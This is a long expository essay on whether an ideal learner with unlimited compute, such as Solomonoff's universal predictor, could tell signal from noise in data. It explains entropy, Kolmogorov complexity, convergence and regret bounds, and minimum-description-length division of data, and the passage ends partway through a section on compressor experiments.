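# Whether an ideal learner with unlimited compute could separate signal from noise and learn how the world works

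## The question and the concepts it needs

Data about the world contain mistakes as well as facts. Tables of measurements contain errors, histories include legends, and the text that companies use to train language models (AI systems that learn to predict the next word) contains contradictory answers to the same question. Theorists of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, study how well a learner could do with such data if computing power were no obstacle. People disagree about whether such a learner could tell the regularities in its data from the errors, and whether it would then have a model of the world that the data came from.

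Suppose a clerk has filled a sheet with 1,000 additions, 900 right and 100 wrong, with no mark showing which are which. A learner that knows no arithmetic reads the sheet and must then predict what the clerk will write for a new sum, 27 + 45. A perfect learner should learn both the rule of addition and that the clerk gets about one answer in ten wrong. If the errors have no pattern, the best prediction gives 72 a probability of about 90% and divides the remaining 10% among wrong answers.

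### Random errors, consistent errors and gaps

That prediction assumed random errors, which are independent from case to case and follow no rule. Nothing on the sheet helps a learner guess which line will contain the next error, so the learner can find out how often the clerk makes errors but very little else about them.

Suppose instead that exactly 100 of the sums require carrying and that the clerk never carries. The clerk would then answer 62 for 27 + 45 every time. This is a consistent error, one that follows a rule, so a learner can learn and predict it. Every line on the sheet follows the same rule (add each column, drop the carry), and a perfect predictor will answer 62 with near certainty. Nothing on the sheet indicates that 900 of the lines are right and 100 are wrong.

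Krestnikov (2026) built the same contrast into real training data in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each of 5,000 mathematical problems appears once with a correct solution and once with a faulty one. In one version of the data the errors are random, and in the other the faulty solutions to each type of problem all follow the same false rule. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, either swapping each name for a random name of the same kind or applying one fixed mapping throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Only the fixed mapping preserves the patterns of which names occur together.

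Data can also mislead by what they leave out. The sheet doesn't give a date, a name, or whether the numbers counted sacks of grain or coins, and a learner can't work these out from the sums, however long it thinks. Missing information can also make something predictable look like random error. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a tossed coin, whose fall looks random but could be calculated from the laws of physics by someone who knew the exact initial conditions. Likewise, the clerk's slips may all come after lunch, but they will look random to a learner if the sheet lists the sums out of order and without times.

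### What makes a learner ideal

An ideal learner has unlimited compute and memory and draws the best inferences that its data and starting assumptions allow. *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) uses such a learner to examine an argument associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky. The argument is that what children hear is too poor a basis for learning a grammar, so some knowledge of language must be innate. It would be a strong argument if even an ideal learner failed on the sentences children hear. Chater and Vitányi proved that an ideal learner can succeed, in a probabilistic sense, given enough sentences.

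If the ideal learner succeeds, this shows only that the data contain the information. A child or a real machine may be unable to extract it. Failure is more informative. Vitányi and Chater (2017) point out in *Identification of Probabilities* that if no algorithm can learn something without limits on time, storage or data, then none can learn it under realistic limits either. Young (2026) adds in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that studying the unlimited case helps us understand the problem that practical systems solve approximately.

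Chater and Vitányi also allowed their learner as much data as it needed. The ideal learner here has limited data, and the difference matters. Suppose we observe that an unknown operation ∘ gives 0 ∘ 0 = 0 and 2 ∘ 2 = 4. Addition and multiplication both fit, and no amount of computation on these two observations would tell the learner which operation it is. A third observation, 3 ∘ 1 = 4, would rule out multiplication if the answers were reliable.

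### Source, prior and log loss

The source is the process that generates the data. Theorists write it as a probability distribution, μ, over sequences of symbols. For a fair coin, μ gives each possible run of three tosses a probability of one eighth. The learner sees a longer and longer opening stretch of one sequence. Chater and Vitányi picture a source as a deterministic machine fed with coin flips, which conveniently combines rule and chance. The learner sees only the machine's output. In the clerk's case, the machine does the adding, and the flips determine when a slip occurs and what it looks like.

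A prior is the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees data, such as one half to "∘ is addition" and one half to "∘ is multiplication". After an observation, Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of nine wrong numbers. The line 3 ∘ 1 = 4 then has a probability of 0.9 under addition and 0.1 ÷ 9, or about 0.011, under multiplication. That one line moves the odds from even to 81 to 1 in favour of addition. When answers are unreliable, no single line can make a learner certain, but it can get close quickly. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that a long enough run of data removes the influence of the initial beliefs, though in practice the choice of prior still matters.

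Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what then happened. With base-two logarithms, the loss is one bit if the learner gave the outcome a probability of 50%, two bits if it gave 25%, and zero if it gave 100%. Language models train on this same score, which is partly why the theory attracts people who work on them.

### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Even a predictor that knows the source exactly will usually pay something. Its average log loss is the entropy of the source. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

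H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Entropy matters because of a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. If someone encodes the outcomes of a source in binary so that a receiver can decode them one by one, the average length of the code words cannot be less than the entropy, and the best code comes within one bit of it. The same lower limit applies to prediction.

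Consider a bit that ought to be 0 but flips to 1 in 10% of cases, each time independently. A learner that knows this gives 0 a probability of 90%. It pays 0.152 bits when the bit arrives intact and 3.322 bits when it has flipped, which comes on average to

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

Other forecasts do worse. A learner that gives 0 a probability of 99% loses 0.677 bits on average, because its loss is large whenever a flip occurs, and one that gives it 80% loses 0.522. No learner can average less than 0.469, because the flips depend on nothing it could examine. If they came instead from a short program whose output only looked random, a learner with enough compute might find the program and predict the flips, and 0.469 would no longer be the minimum.

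Prediction loss on the sheet of sums also has a floor. If the clerk slips at random on one line in ten, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of nine wrong numbers, each answer has an entropy of 0.786 bits: 0.469 for whether there is a slip and 0.317 for which wrong number it produces. The answers of the clerk who never carries have zero entropy once the sums are known, so an ideal learner could predict them perfectly while giving a wrong answer to every sum that needs a carry.

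Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is a property of a single object, whereas entropy is a property of a source. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. The first million binary digits of π have a small K because a fixed program can compute them, with only about 30 more bits to specify where to stop. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a K of about a million, because there is no shorter way to specify them than listing them. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

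Entropy and K can differ. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however long and intricate the messages are. The two measures are close on average when the source itself is simple, because the expected K of its outputs exceeds its entropy by no more than the complexity of the source plus a constant.

No program can calculate K for every string, however long it runs. A program can find ever shorter descriptions of the data, but in general it cannot prove that it has found the shortest. An ideal learner that always finds the shortest description therefore does something no computer could do, however large, and Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that this is true of theirs.

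### Prediction, division and recovery

People who ask whether an ideal learner could separate signal from noise tend to confuse three tasks: predicting the next item well, dividing the data into a rule and what the rule leaves unexplained, and recovering the process that produced the data.

Good prediction means an average log loss close to the entropy floor. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that prediction is what ultimately matters, because decisions depend on what will happen next and models are useful only for forecasting it. A learner can predict well without stating a rule or listing the lines that contain errors. For example, it may average the forecasts of thousands of hypotheses, some with carrying and some without.

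Separating signal from noise means dividing the data on the sheet, as it stands, into two parts. Signal is the part that follows a rule a learner could reuse, and noise is the rest. Signal in this sense need not be true. The clerk who never carries follows a reusable rule, so the resulting wrong answers are signal. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a formal tool for making this division, the algorithmic sufficient statistic, which extracts the meaningful information in an object and leaves the remainder as accidental.

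Recovering the process requires still more. For example, one office might have a single clerk who errs on each line with a probability of 10%, while another assigns each line at random to one of ten clerks, nine of whom never err and one of whom always does. If the wrong answers look alike in both offices and the sheets show no handwriting, the two offices produce exactly the same distribution over sheets. An ideal learner could predict the sheets from either office as well as possible and still have no evidence about which office produced them. Vitányi and Chater make the general point that a method which learns only probabilities cannot distinguish between models that generate the same distribution over possible observations. A feature of the source is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, as these sheets would for the error rate but not for the number of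 clerks.

### Where the question comes from

The modern form of the question began with Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recounts that he was looking for a general method of discovery by about age 16. At Dartmouth he presented a paper on machines that learn by induction, when most of his colleagues preferred logic. He set out his solution in a February 1960 report and two 1964 papers. It treats every program that could have produced the data as a possible explanation and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who was interested in information and randomness, independently published the related complexity measure, the length of the shortest program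 that produces the data, in 1965.

Language models brought the programme back into discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* recounts that in September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that models such as GPT are neither agents nor genies. An argument about the limit of training grew around that description. It holds that because text records measurements, experiments and conversations, a model whose log loss on text kept falling would have to learn the regularities of whatever produced the text, and the world is a large part of that. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a talk transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He presented compression to the shortest possible program as the ideal way to learn from unlabelled data, conceded that no computer can carry it out, and suggested that training neural networks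 is a small-scale version of it.

Researchers disagree about how closely language model training resembles Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite position. Young makes a narrower objection, that Solomonoff's method predicts the continuation of one sequence and doesn't naturally account for learning from a collection of separate texts. Young extends the method to cover that case. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines the robustness of universal predictors that a network learns through training.

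There are four main views about the ideal learner. The most hopeful, which Rathmanner and Hutter defend, is that a universal predictor of Solomonoff's kind learns any computable source despite the noise. The second is that no learner succeeds without an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well, and that compute cannot replace a suitable bias. The third is that the data may not determine what the world behind them is like, even for a learner that predicts them perfectly. The fourth, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops, is that the line between signal and noise depends on the observer's computing power.

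## The case for yes: a universal predictor learns any computable source despite noise

The most hopeful view rests on a theorem about a predictor called M, which averages the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program could express. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, recounts that Solomonoff published the first error bound for M 14 years after the method itself. If a program can calculate the source's probabilities, M's forecasts approach those probabilities, and the total squared difference between the two stays finite however long the data run. This holds even when the data contain random errors.

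### Weighing hypotheses instead of eliminating them

*Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) begins with noise-free data, such as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test. Suppose a learner has a numbered list of hypotheses, each of which predicts one exact sequence. It predicts with the first hypothesis that fits the data so far, and after a mistake it moves down to the next one that fits. If the true hypothesis is number 1,000,000, the learner could make 999,999 mistakes before reaching it. It can do much better by following the majority of the hypotheses that still fit. When each symbol is 0 or 1, every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a list of a million allows at most 19 mistakes. An infinite list has no majority, but the learner can give the hypotheses weights that sum to at most one and predict the symbol with more total weight behind it.

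Elimination fails as soon as the data contain a random error. In the earlier example, the bits should all be 0 but flip to 1 in 10% of cases. The first flip eliminates the nearly right hypothesis "always 0". The remaining hypotheses happen to have put a 1 in exactly the right places so far, but they don't help predict the next flip.

The solution is to let each hypothesis be a probability distribution over sequences. One such hypothesis is "always 0, with 10% random flips", and a flip lowers its weight without ruling it out. Suppose the first 100 bits contain 10 flips. This hypothesis gives that sequence a probability of 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, or about 2^(−46.9), while the hypothesis "fair coin" gives it 2^(−100). The weight of the noisy rule therefore rises by a factor of about 2^53 relative to the coin's, despite the ten flips.

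### Building the universal mixture

Building M requires a list of hypotheses and a weight for each. The list contains every probability distribution over sequences that a computer program can calculate. It includes "addition with 10% random slips", "addition without carrying", and every other combination of a computable rule and a computable error rate. Hutter remarks that it also includes all of today's valid theories in physics. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, extended the list slightly to include programs that may stop producing output partway through, because no algorithm can filter these out. M's probabilities can therefore add up to slightly less than one, which does not affect the proof.

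A hypothesis ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. If that program is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and if it is 20 bits long, the weight is about a millionth. Each weight equals the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, the tosses can produce only one program, so the weights add up to at most one.

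The universal mixture gives the data x the probability

M(x) = 2^(−K(ν₁)) ν₁(x) + 2^(−K(ν₂)) ν₂(x) + …

To find the probability that the next symbol is 1, we divide M's probability for "x followed by 1" by M(x). This is the same as averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses after updating their weights by Bayes's rule. The update moves weight towards hypotheses with a low log loss. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which adopts it in a framework for several agents that learn at once.

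Rathmanner and Hutter reach practically the same predictor from another starting point. They assume that some program of ℓ bits produces the data without randomness, and they treat every string of ℓ bits as equally likely to be that program. A program that uses only its first 10 bits then counts many times, once for each way of filling the other ℓ − 10, and its share of the total is again 1/1,024. So the preference for short programs follows from treating all strings alike. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. The second also covers noisy data, because a program can store the rule in its first part and the flips in the rest.

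### The proof in three steps

The proof compares M with the true source μ, which is somewhere on the list. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). A sum of this kind cannot be smaller than any of its terms, so for all data x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x).

Theorists call this property dominance. If the source has a 100-bit description, M assigns any data at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the source assigns them. This small factor stays the same as the data grow, whereas the probability of any particular noisy sequence keeps shrinking. The same inequality holds, with different weights, for a weighted average over any countable list of hypotheses, the form that *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* uses.

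The second step turns probabilities into log loss. A predictor's total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to x as a whole, because multiplying the probabilities of successive symbols corresponds to adding their losses. Taking minus the base-two logarithm of both sides gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of μ + K(μ).

M therefore loses at most K(μ) bits more than a predictor that used the source μ from the start. Since this bound holds for every sequence, it also holds on average over the sequences the source produces. Hutter calls the averaged version the basis of all the error estimates.

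The third step goes from loss to errors in the forecasts. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is y and M's forecast is z. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the expected excess loss from using z is at least 2(y − z)² if we measure loss with natural logarithms. For example, if the true probability is 10% and the forecast is 20%, the excess loss is 0.053 bits. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, in natural units, so this comes to 0.037, which is indeed more than 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. Over all positions together, the expected excess cannot exceed K(μ) ln 2 natural units, so

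expected sum of (y − z)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

The right-hand side does not depend on the length of the data. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares approach zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Under the program-based definition of M, the bound also includes a constant that does not depend on the data. For alphabets with more than two symbols, Hutter's version sums the squared errors over all possible symbols and has K(μ) ln 2 on the right-hand side.

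One fixed function, M, can converge to every computable source. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains that different sources typically produce different sequences, so the past data determine which probabilities M's forecasts approach. Other weights would not do significantly better. If each of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits is equally likely to come next, any learner must lose at least 100 bits on average.

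### A source with a 100-bit description

Suppose a source repeats a fixed pattern of 0s and 1s but flips each bit independently with 10% probability, and its shortest description is 100 bits long. Over 10,000 bits, a predictor that knew the pattern and the flip rate would still lose about 4,690 bits on average, because the noise has an entropy of 0.469 bits per position. M would lose at most about 4,790 bits on average, and a learner that treated the data as fair coin tosses would lose 10,000. Over a million bits, the minimum expected loss rises to about 469,000 bits, and M's expected loss is still at most about 100 bits higher.

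The expected sum of M's squared errors is at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 35, over any number of bits. This allows about 3,500 forecasts that miss by ten percentage points, such as 80% instead of the correct 90%. The guarantee is weak early on, because these misses could make up about a third of the first 10,000 forecasts. They would be only 0.35% of the first million.

The result is better for someone who only wants to guess each bit. M's best guess differs from an informed predictor's only when M assigns a probability of 50% or less to the likelier bit, whose true probability is 90%. Each such forecast has an expected excess loss of at least 0.531 bits, the difference between 1 and 0.469. Because the total expected excess loss is at most 100 bits, M makes at most 188 of these forecasts on average, and they add at most about 151 wrong guesses. The informed predictor itself would guess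 wrong about 100,000 times in a million bits.

The loss from a decision can depend on more than whether a guess was wrong. *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) gives the example of choosing between sunglasses and an umbrella, where the loss in the rain is 1 for sunglasses and 0.1 for an umbrella. Hutter proved that a person who acts on M's forecasts has a greater total loss than one who knows the source, but that once the informed person's loss is large, the difference grows at most in proportion to the square root of that loss. The extra loss per decision therefore goes to zero.

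These figures are averages, so an unlucky sequence could exceed them. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) shows that large excesses are very unlikely. It measures error with the Hellinger distance, the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. In the 100-bit example, the expected total error is at most about 69, and by the paper's bound the chance that the total exceeds 90 is less than 1 in 20,000.

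We cannot tell from the theorem when the errors will happen. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff concluded from the finite total that the error on each bit must fall faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. Hutter had already objected to a similar claim in a textbook, because the errors need not decline steadily. For example, if the source changed its pattern at the millionth bit, M's errors would rise again for a time.

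Rathmanner and Hutter describe a bound on future errors that depends mainly on how much of the source's description is missing from the past data. In their example, a source repeats one complicated image and takes about a million bits to describe, so the bound on total errors is large. Once the learner has seen the image, however, only the instruction to repeat it is left to describe, so few errors remain.

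### Questions with noisy answers

The clerk's sheet differs from a single sequence because the learner sees the sums and has to predict only the answers. Solomonoff proved a version of the theorem for this case, and it allows the answers to be noisy. If the shortest description of how the answers depend on the questions is k bits long, the total expected squared error, over every symbol of every answer, is less than k ln 2.

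For the clerk who makes random mistakes, the description contains the rule of addition, the error rate and how the wrong numbers arise. With enough lines, the predictor's forecasts for this clerk would approach the best possible ones. The same holds for the clerk who never carries, and the forecasts would include his wrong answers.

The bound allows for new errors when the subject changes. Solomonoff anticipated the objection that a system which has answered many algebra questions will surely do badly if the questions suddenly turn to linguistics, even though the bound seems to imply that its errors will stay small. He replied that a source able to answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one limited to algebra, which raises k and therefore the bound.

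### Why memorising the flips gains nothing

M's list also contains hypotheses that memorise noise. One combines the repeated pattern with a record of where the flips fell in the first 10,000 bits. It gives those data a probability of one, whereas the noisy hypothesis gives them only about 2^(−4,690). But recording random flips at a rate of 10% over 10,000 positions makes the program about 4,690 bits longer on average, for the same reason that no predictor can have a lower loss.

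The memorising hypothesis therefore starts with a weight of about 2^(−4,790), compared with 2^(−100) for the noisy one. After 10,000 bits the two have roughly equal weight, because the memorising hypothesis's lower loss only offsets its longer program. Its weight is still somewhat lower, since its program must also specify where the record ends. For a typical length of this size, that takes at least another 13 bits, which divides the weight by about 10,000.

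The record also doesn't help predict the next bit. If the memorising hypothesis predicts no more flips, its weight falls to zero at the next flip, which comes after about ten bits on average. If it predicts random flips from then on, its forecasts are identical to those of the noisy hypothesis, so it doesn't matter which of them has the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter make the general point that a hypothesis which hard-codes complicated evidence is at least as complex as that evidence, so its weight is small from the start.

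Coincidences can still distort M's forecasts for a while. Suppose the first three flips happen to fall on the 10th, 20th and 30th bits. The rule "flip every tenth bit" would then have about 14 bits less loss than the hypothesis that flips are random. If the rule makes the description 14 bits longer, M gives the two hypotheses equal weight. The false rule will probably fail within the next ten bits, because the chance that random flips again hit the tenth bit and no other is about 4%. The proof covers all such coincidences, since it holds whichever hypotheses compete with the true one. Together they add at most K(μ) bits to M's expected loss.

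### A guarantee against every computable rival

The second step of the proof did not depend on μ having produced the data. The inequality holds for any hypothesis ν on the list and any data x:

total loss of M on x − total loss of ν on x ≤ K(ν).

The left-hand side is M's regret relative to ν. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the theorem for mixtures in general in *Solomonoff induction*, where the regret is at most the logarithm of one divided by the rival's starting weight. Young states it for Solomonoff's predictor. The bound holds for every individual sequence, whatever its source, even if an opponent who knew M chose it. If some computable method with a 500-bit description predicts a sheet of a million lines well, M's total loss on that sheet exceeds the method's by at most 500 bits, or an average of 0.0005 bits per line.

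Sterkenburg compares this result to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that no one can prove that induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it succeeds whenever success is possible. The regret theorem comes close to that. But Sterkenburg notes that M's forecasts can fail to converge on a sequence where some computable predictor's forecasts do converge. M can also have a small regret but a large loss. On a million tosses of a fair coin, every predictor, including M, loses at least a million bits on average. M is also not computable, so no one could actually use it.

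The regret theorem is useful even when no program can calculate the source's probabilities. If a coin lands heads with a probability whose digits no program can produce, a very short program can still predict it well by counting. The program uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n tosses. M's total loss exceeds that program's by at most the program's complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter generalise this to any source. If some computable predictor does well on it, so does M.

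### Forecasts of the distant future

The bounds so far concern the next symbol, but in 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that covers the whole future. If a forecaster gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under the true source, then with probability one, the largest difference between the forecaster's probability and the true one, over all events in the infinite future, approaches zero as the data accumulate. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, describes this as apparently the first general mathematical result about the convergence of successful forecasters' predictions.

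Dominance ensures that M meets this condition for every computable source. The events may involve infinitely many symbols, such as "the share of flips will settle at 10%" or "every raven that ever appears will be black". Rathmanner and Hutter apply the theorem to the raven example, which philosophers have long used to ask how finitely many observations can support a claim about infinitely many cases. If the source never produces a non-black raven, the probability M assigns to every raven being black approaches one.

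Individual flips remain unpredictable. M's probability for a flip a thousand bits ahead approaches 10%, which is all the source determines. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a learner cannot use it to work out how much data would be enough for a long-range forecast.

### Exceptional sequences and rare events

A fair coin could land heads forever, but the probability of this is zero. Convergence with probability one allows M to fail on such sequences, as long as all of them together have probability zero. One might expect M to fail only on sequences that look wrong for their source, as endless heads does for a fair coin. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf made this idea precise by defining a sequence as random for a source if it passes every effective test of randomness, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Such a sequence is called Martin-Löf random.

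For at least one version of M, there is a Martin-Löf random sequence of fair coin tosses on which the forecasts never settle at one half. Hutter and Muchnik constructed this counterexample. They also report an error in the supposed proof, given in one textbook and one later paper, that M converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences. The counterexample is compatible with the regret theorem, because M can do better than the true source on some tosses and worse on others while the total difference remains bounded.

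Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether every version of M fails in this way. They found a predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but it is not universal, meaning it lacks M's dominance over the whole list. Their counterexample shows that passing every test of randomness does not guarantee convergence, but it has no practical importance for a learner, since the chance of meeting any such sequence is zero. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) continues this work by characterising two standard definitions of randomness using a weaker form of convergence than Blackwell and Dubins's.

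Rare events are a more practical limitation. The difference between M's forecasts and the true probabilities goes to zero, but their ratio may not approach one. Hutter gives an example with a mixture of two hypotheses. Under the true one, the probability of a 1 at position t is 1/(2t³), and under the other it is 1/(2t²). On a long run of zeros, both probabilities go to zero and so does the error in the mixture's forecast, but the forecast becomes too high by a factor that grows without limit. A learner could be nearly perfect by the theorem's measure and still greatly overestimate the chance of a very rare error.

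After n zeros in a row, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next bit being 1, so the probability is higher when n is easier to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a 1 is therefore more likely under M after 1,000,000 zeros than after 982,093, though the probability is almost negligible in both cases.

### Good predictions without one true hypothesis

The theorem concerns M's forecasts, which can be excellent even if M's weights never concentrate on the true hypothesis. Hutter notes that this may happen when other hypotheses remain indistinguishable from the true one in the long run. The list of hypotheses also doesn't separate sources that produce the same distribution over sheets, so the office with one clerk and the office with ten count as a single hypothesis.

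Other hypotheses differ only in what they predict about data the learner has not yet seen. For example, one hypothesis might be "always 0, with 10% random flips", and another might be the same up to the trillionth bit and then switch to "always 1, with 10% random flips". No dataset shorter than a trillion bits can change the odds between them, so M gives the first more weight only because its description is shorter. If the second is true, M will predict well for a trillion bits and then do badly. If the switch adds 30 bits to the description, M's forecasts would recover after about a dozen symbols, and the bound would still hold because it allows more loss for a longer description.

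## Dividing a finite dataset into regularity and noise

M would predict the clerk's next answer well, but it would not mark any line on the sheet as a slip. Its forecasts are averages over many hypotheses, which differ on which parts of the data follow the rule and which are accidental. In algorithmic statistics, a branch of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the aim is instead to find the best single division of a finite dataset into a regular part and a random part.

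*Algorithmic statistics revisited* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2015) introduces the problem with two sequences of 100 coin tosses, one irregular and one all heads. A fair coin gives each sequence a probability of 2^(−100), yet it seems a good explanation of the first and a bad explanation of the second. The difference is in their Kolmogorov complexity, which is high for the irregular sequence and low for the 100 heads. Complexity also explains why "this coin always produces exactly this sequence" is a poor explanation of the irregular tosses, since that hypothesis is as complicated as the data.

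### Two-part codes

A two-part code first describes a model and then describes the data using that model. Under the minimum description length principle, introduced by the information theorist Jorma Rissanen, the best model is the one that minimizes the total length of the two parts. In the simplest version, a model is a finite set S of possible datasets that includes the actual dataset x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and identifying x among the set's |S| members takes log₂|S| bits.

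Suppose x is a string of 1,000 bits that alternates between 0 and 1, except that 100 randomly chosen bits have flipped. The exact number of bits needed to describe a model depends on the universal computer, but the figures might be as follows.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Alternating strings with exactly 100 flips | 40 | 464 | 504 |
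| The same, with the flips in the first half recorded | 274 | 230 | 504 |
| x alone | 504 | 0 | 504 |

The 464 bits are the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 positions out of 1,000. The third model assumes that 50 of the flips fall in each half, and recording the first 50 takes as many bits as it saves. No richer model shortens the total, for the same reason that memorising flips gives M no advantage.

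The clerk's sheet divides in the same way if we take the sums as given. The model is the rule of addition with 100 slips. The second part uses 464 bits to identify the wrong lines and 317 to record the wrong numbers, so this code does pick out the slips. The second part is empty for the clerk who never carries.

Committing to one model can make predictions worse. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with evidence that makes the first value twice as likely as the second. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best forecast is the weighted average of the two values, 4/9. Two-part codes are also awkward for neural networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that encoding a network's parameters requires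 rounding them first, and that the choice of precision affects the balance between the two parts of the code.

### The structure function

The structure function shows how good a model one can get for a given number of bits:

h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the alternating string, h stays near 1,000 until α reaches about 40 bits, when it drops to 464. It then falls by one bit for each bit added to α, reaching zero when α is 504. Apart from small error terms, h can never fall below K(x) − α, because the two parts together cannot be shorter than the shortest description of x.

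A model is a sufficient statistic if its two parts add up to about K(x). The last three models in the table meet this condition, including the one that memorises everything. The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest of them, here "alternating with exactly 100 flips". Its complexity, 40 bits, is the sophistication of x. A typical run of fair coin tosses has a high K but almost no sophistication, because the simple model "all strings of this length" is sufficient.

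Randomness deficiency measures the regularity in a string x that a model S does not capture. It equals log₂|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest description of x given S. For the alternating string, the deficiency is about 500 bits when S is the set of all 1,000-bit strings and near zero when S is the minimal sufficient statistic.

These theorems hold only up to error terms proportional to the logarithm of the data's length. For 1,000 bits that logarithm is about 10, and the constant multiplying it may be large, so the theorems could not be used to confirm a 40-bit rule in a string that short. The figures in the table instead come from counting the possibilities directly. For much longer data, the error terms become negligible relative to the data's length.

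### Arbitrary facts can count as noise

The minimal sufficient statistic may leave out information that a learner would want to keep. Suppose the string repeats an arbitrary 50-bit block 20 times, again with 100 random flips. A model that specifies the block takes about 90 bits and leaves 464 for the flips. A model that specifies only that some 50-bit block repeats takes about 40 bits and leaves 514, because the second part must then describe the block as well as the flips. Both totals are 554 bits, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the second, shorter model, which leaves the contents of the block in with the noise.

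Yet anyone who wants to predict the next 50 bits needs to know the block. It is signal in that a learner can reuse it, even though it is as arbitrary as a coin toss. Many facts about the world are like this, such as the name of a country's capital. A learner can keep them by choosing a more complex sufficient statistic, but then the length of the code doesn't determine how complex the statistic should be. Vitányi and Li acknowledge that there are many ways to divide meaningful from random information. Their example is a painting, where the relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or even finer detail, depending on one's interests.

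### Denoising and what the theorem guarantees

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, extend the theory so that the model is itself a cleaned-up version of the data. The user first chooses a distortion measure, a rule for how far apart two objects are. For strings of bits it could be the share of positions that differ. For sound it could give little weight to frequencies that nobody can hear. The algorithmic rate-distortion function is then the complexity of the simplest object within a distance δ of x:

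r(δ) = min K(y), over all y with d(x, y) ≤ δ.

To denoise x, we choose the object y that achieves this minimum. Suppose we pick x at random from all the strings that differ from a clean n-bit string in at most a fraction δ of positions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, with high probability, the difference between x and the simplest string within δ of it is random, meaning that even someone who knew the simplest string would need nearly as many bits to describe the difference as to describe a typical set of flips of that size. The chance that the difference contains more than β bits of regularity is at most 2^(−β) multiplied by a fixed power of n.

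The theorem doesn't guarantee that the cleaned string matches the original. Suppose the original alternates except for one deliberate irregularity, and 100 random flips then change other bits. The noisy string differs from perfect alternation in 101 places. A candidate within 100 flips of the noisy string must keep at least one of those differences, and the simplest candidate keeps whichever is easiest to describe, probably not the deliberate one. The differences it removes still look random. The guarantee also assumes a known noise level and random errors, so an error that follows a short rule would survive the cleaning.

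### Experiments with a real compressor

Since no program can calculate K, Vereshchagin and Vitányi suggest replacing it with the size of a compressed file, "admittedly with a leap of faith". De Rooij and Vitányi tested this in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, using a compressor similar to the program bzip2. To find objects that were both compressible and close to the input, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined candidates and kept the best. Some runs took weeks on a desktop computer.

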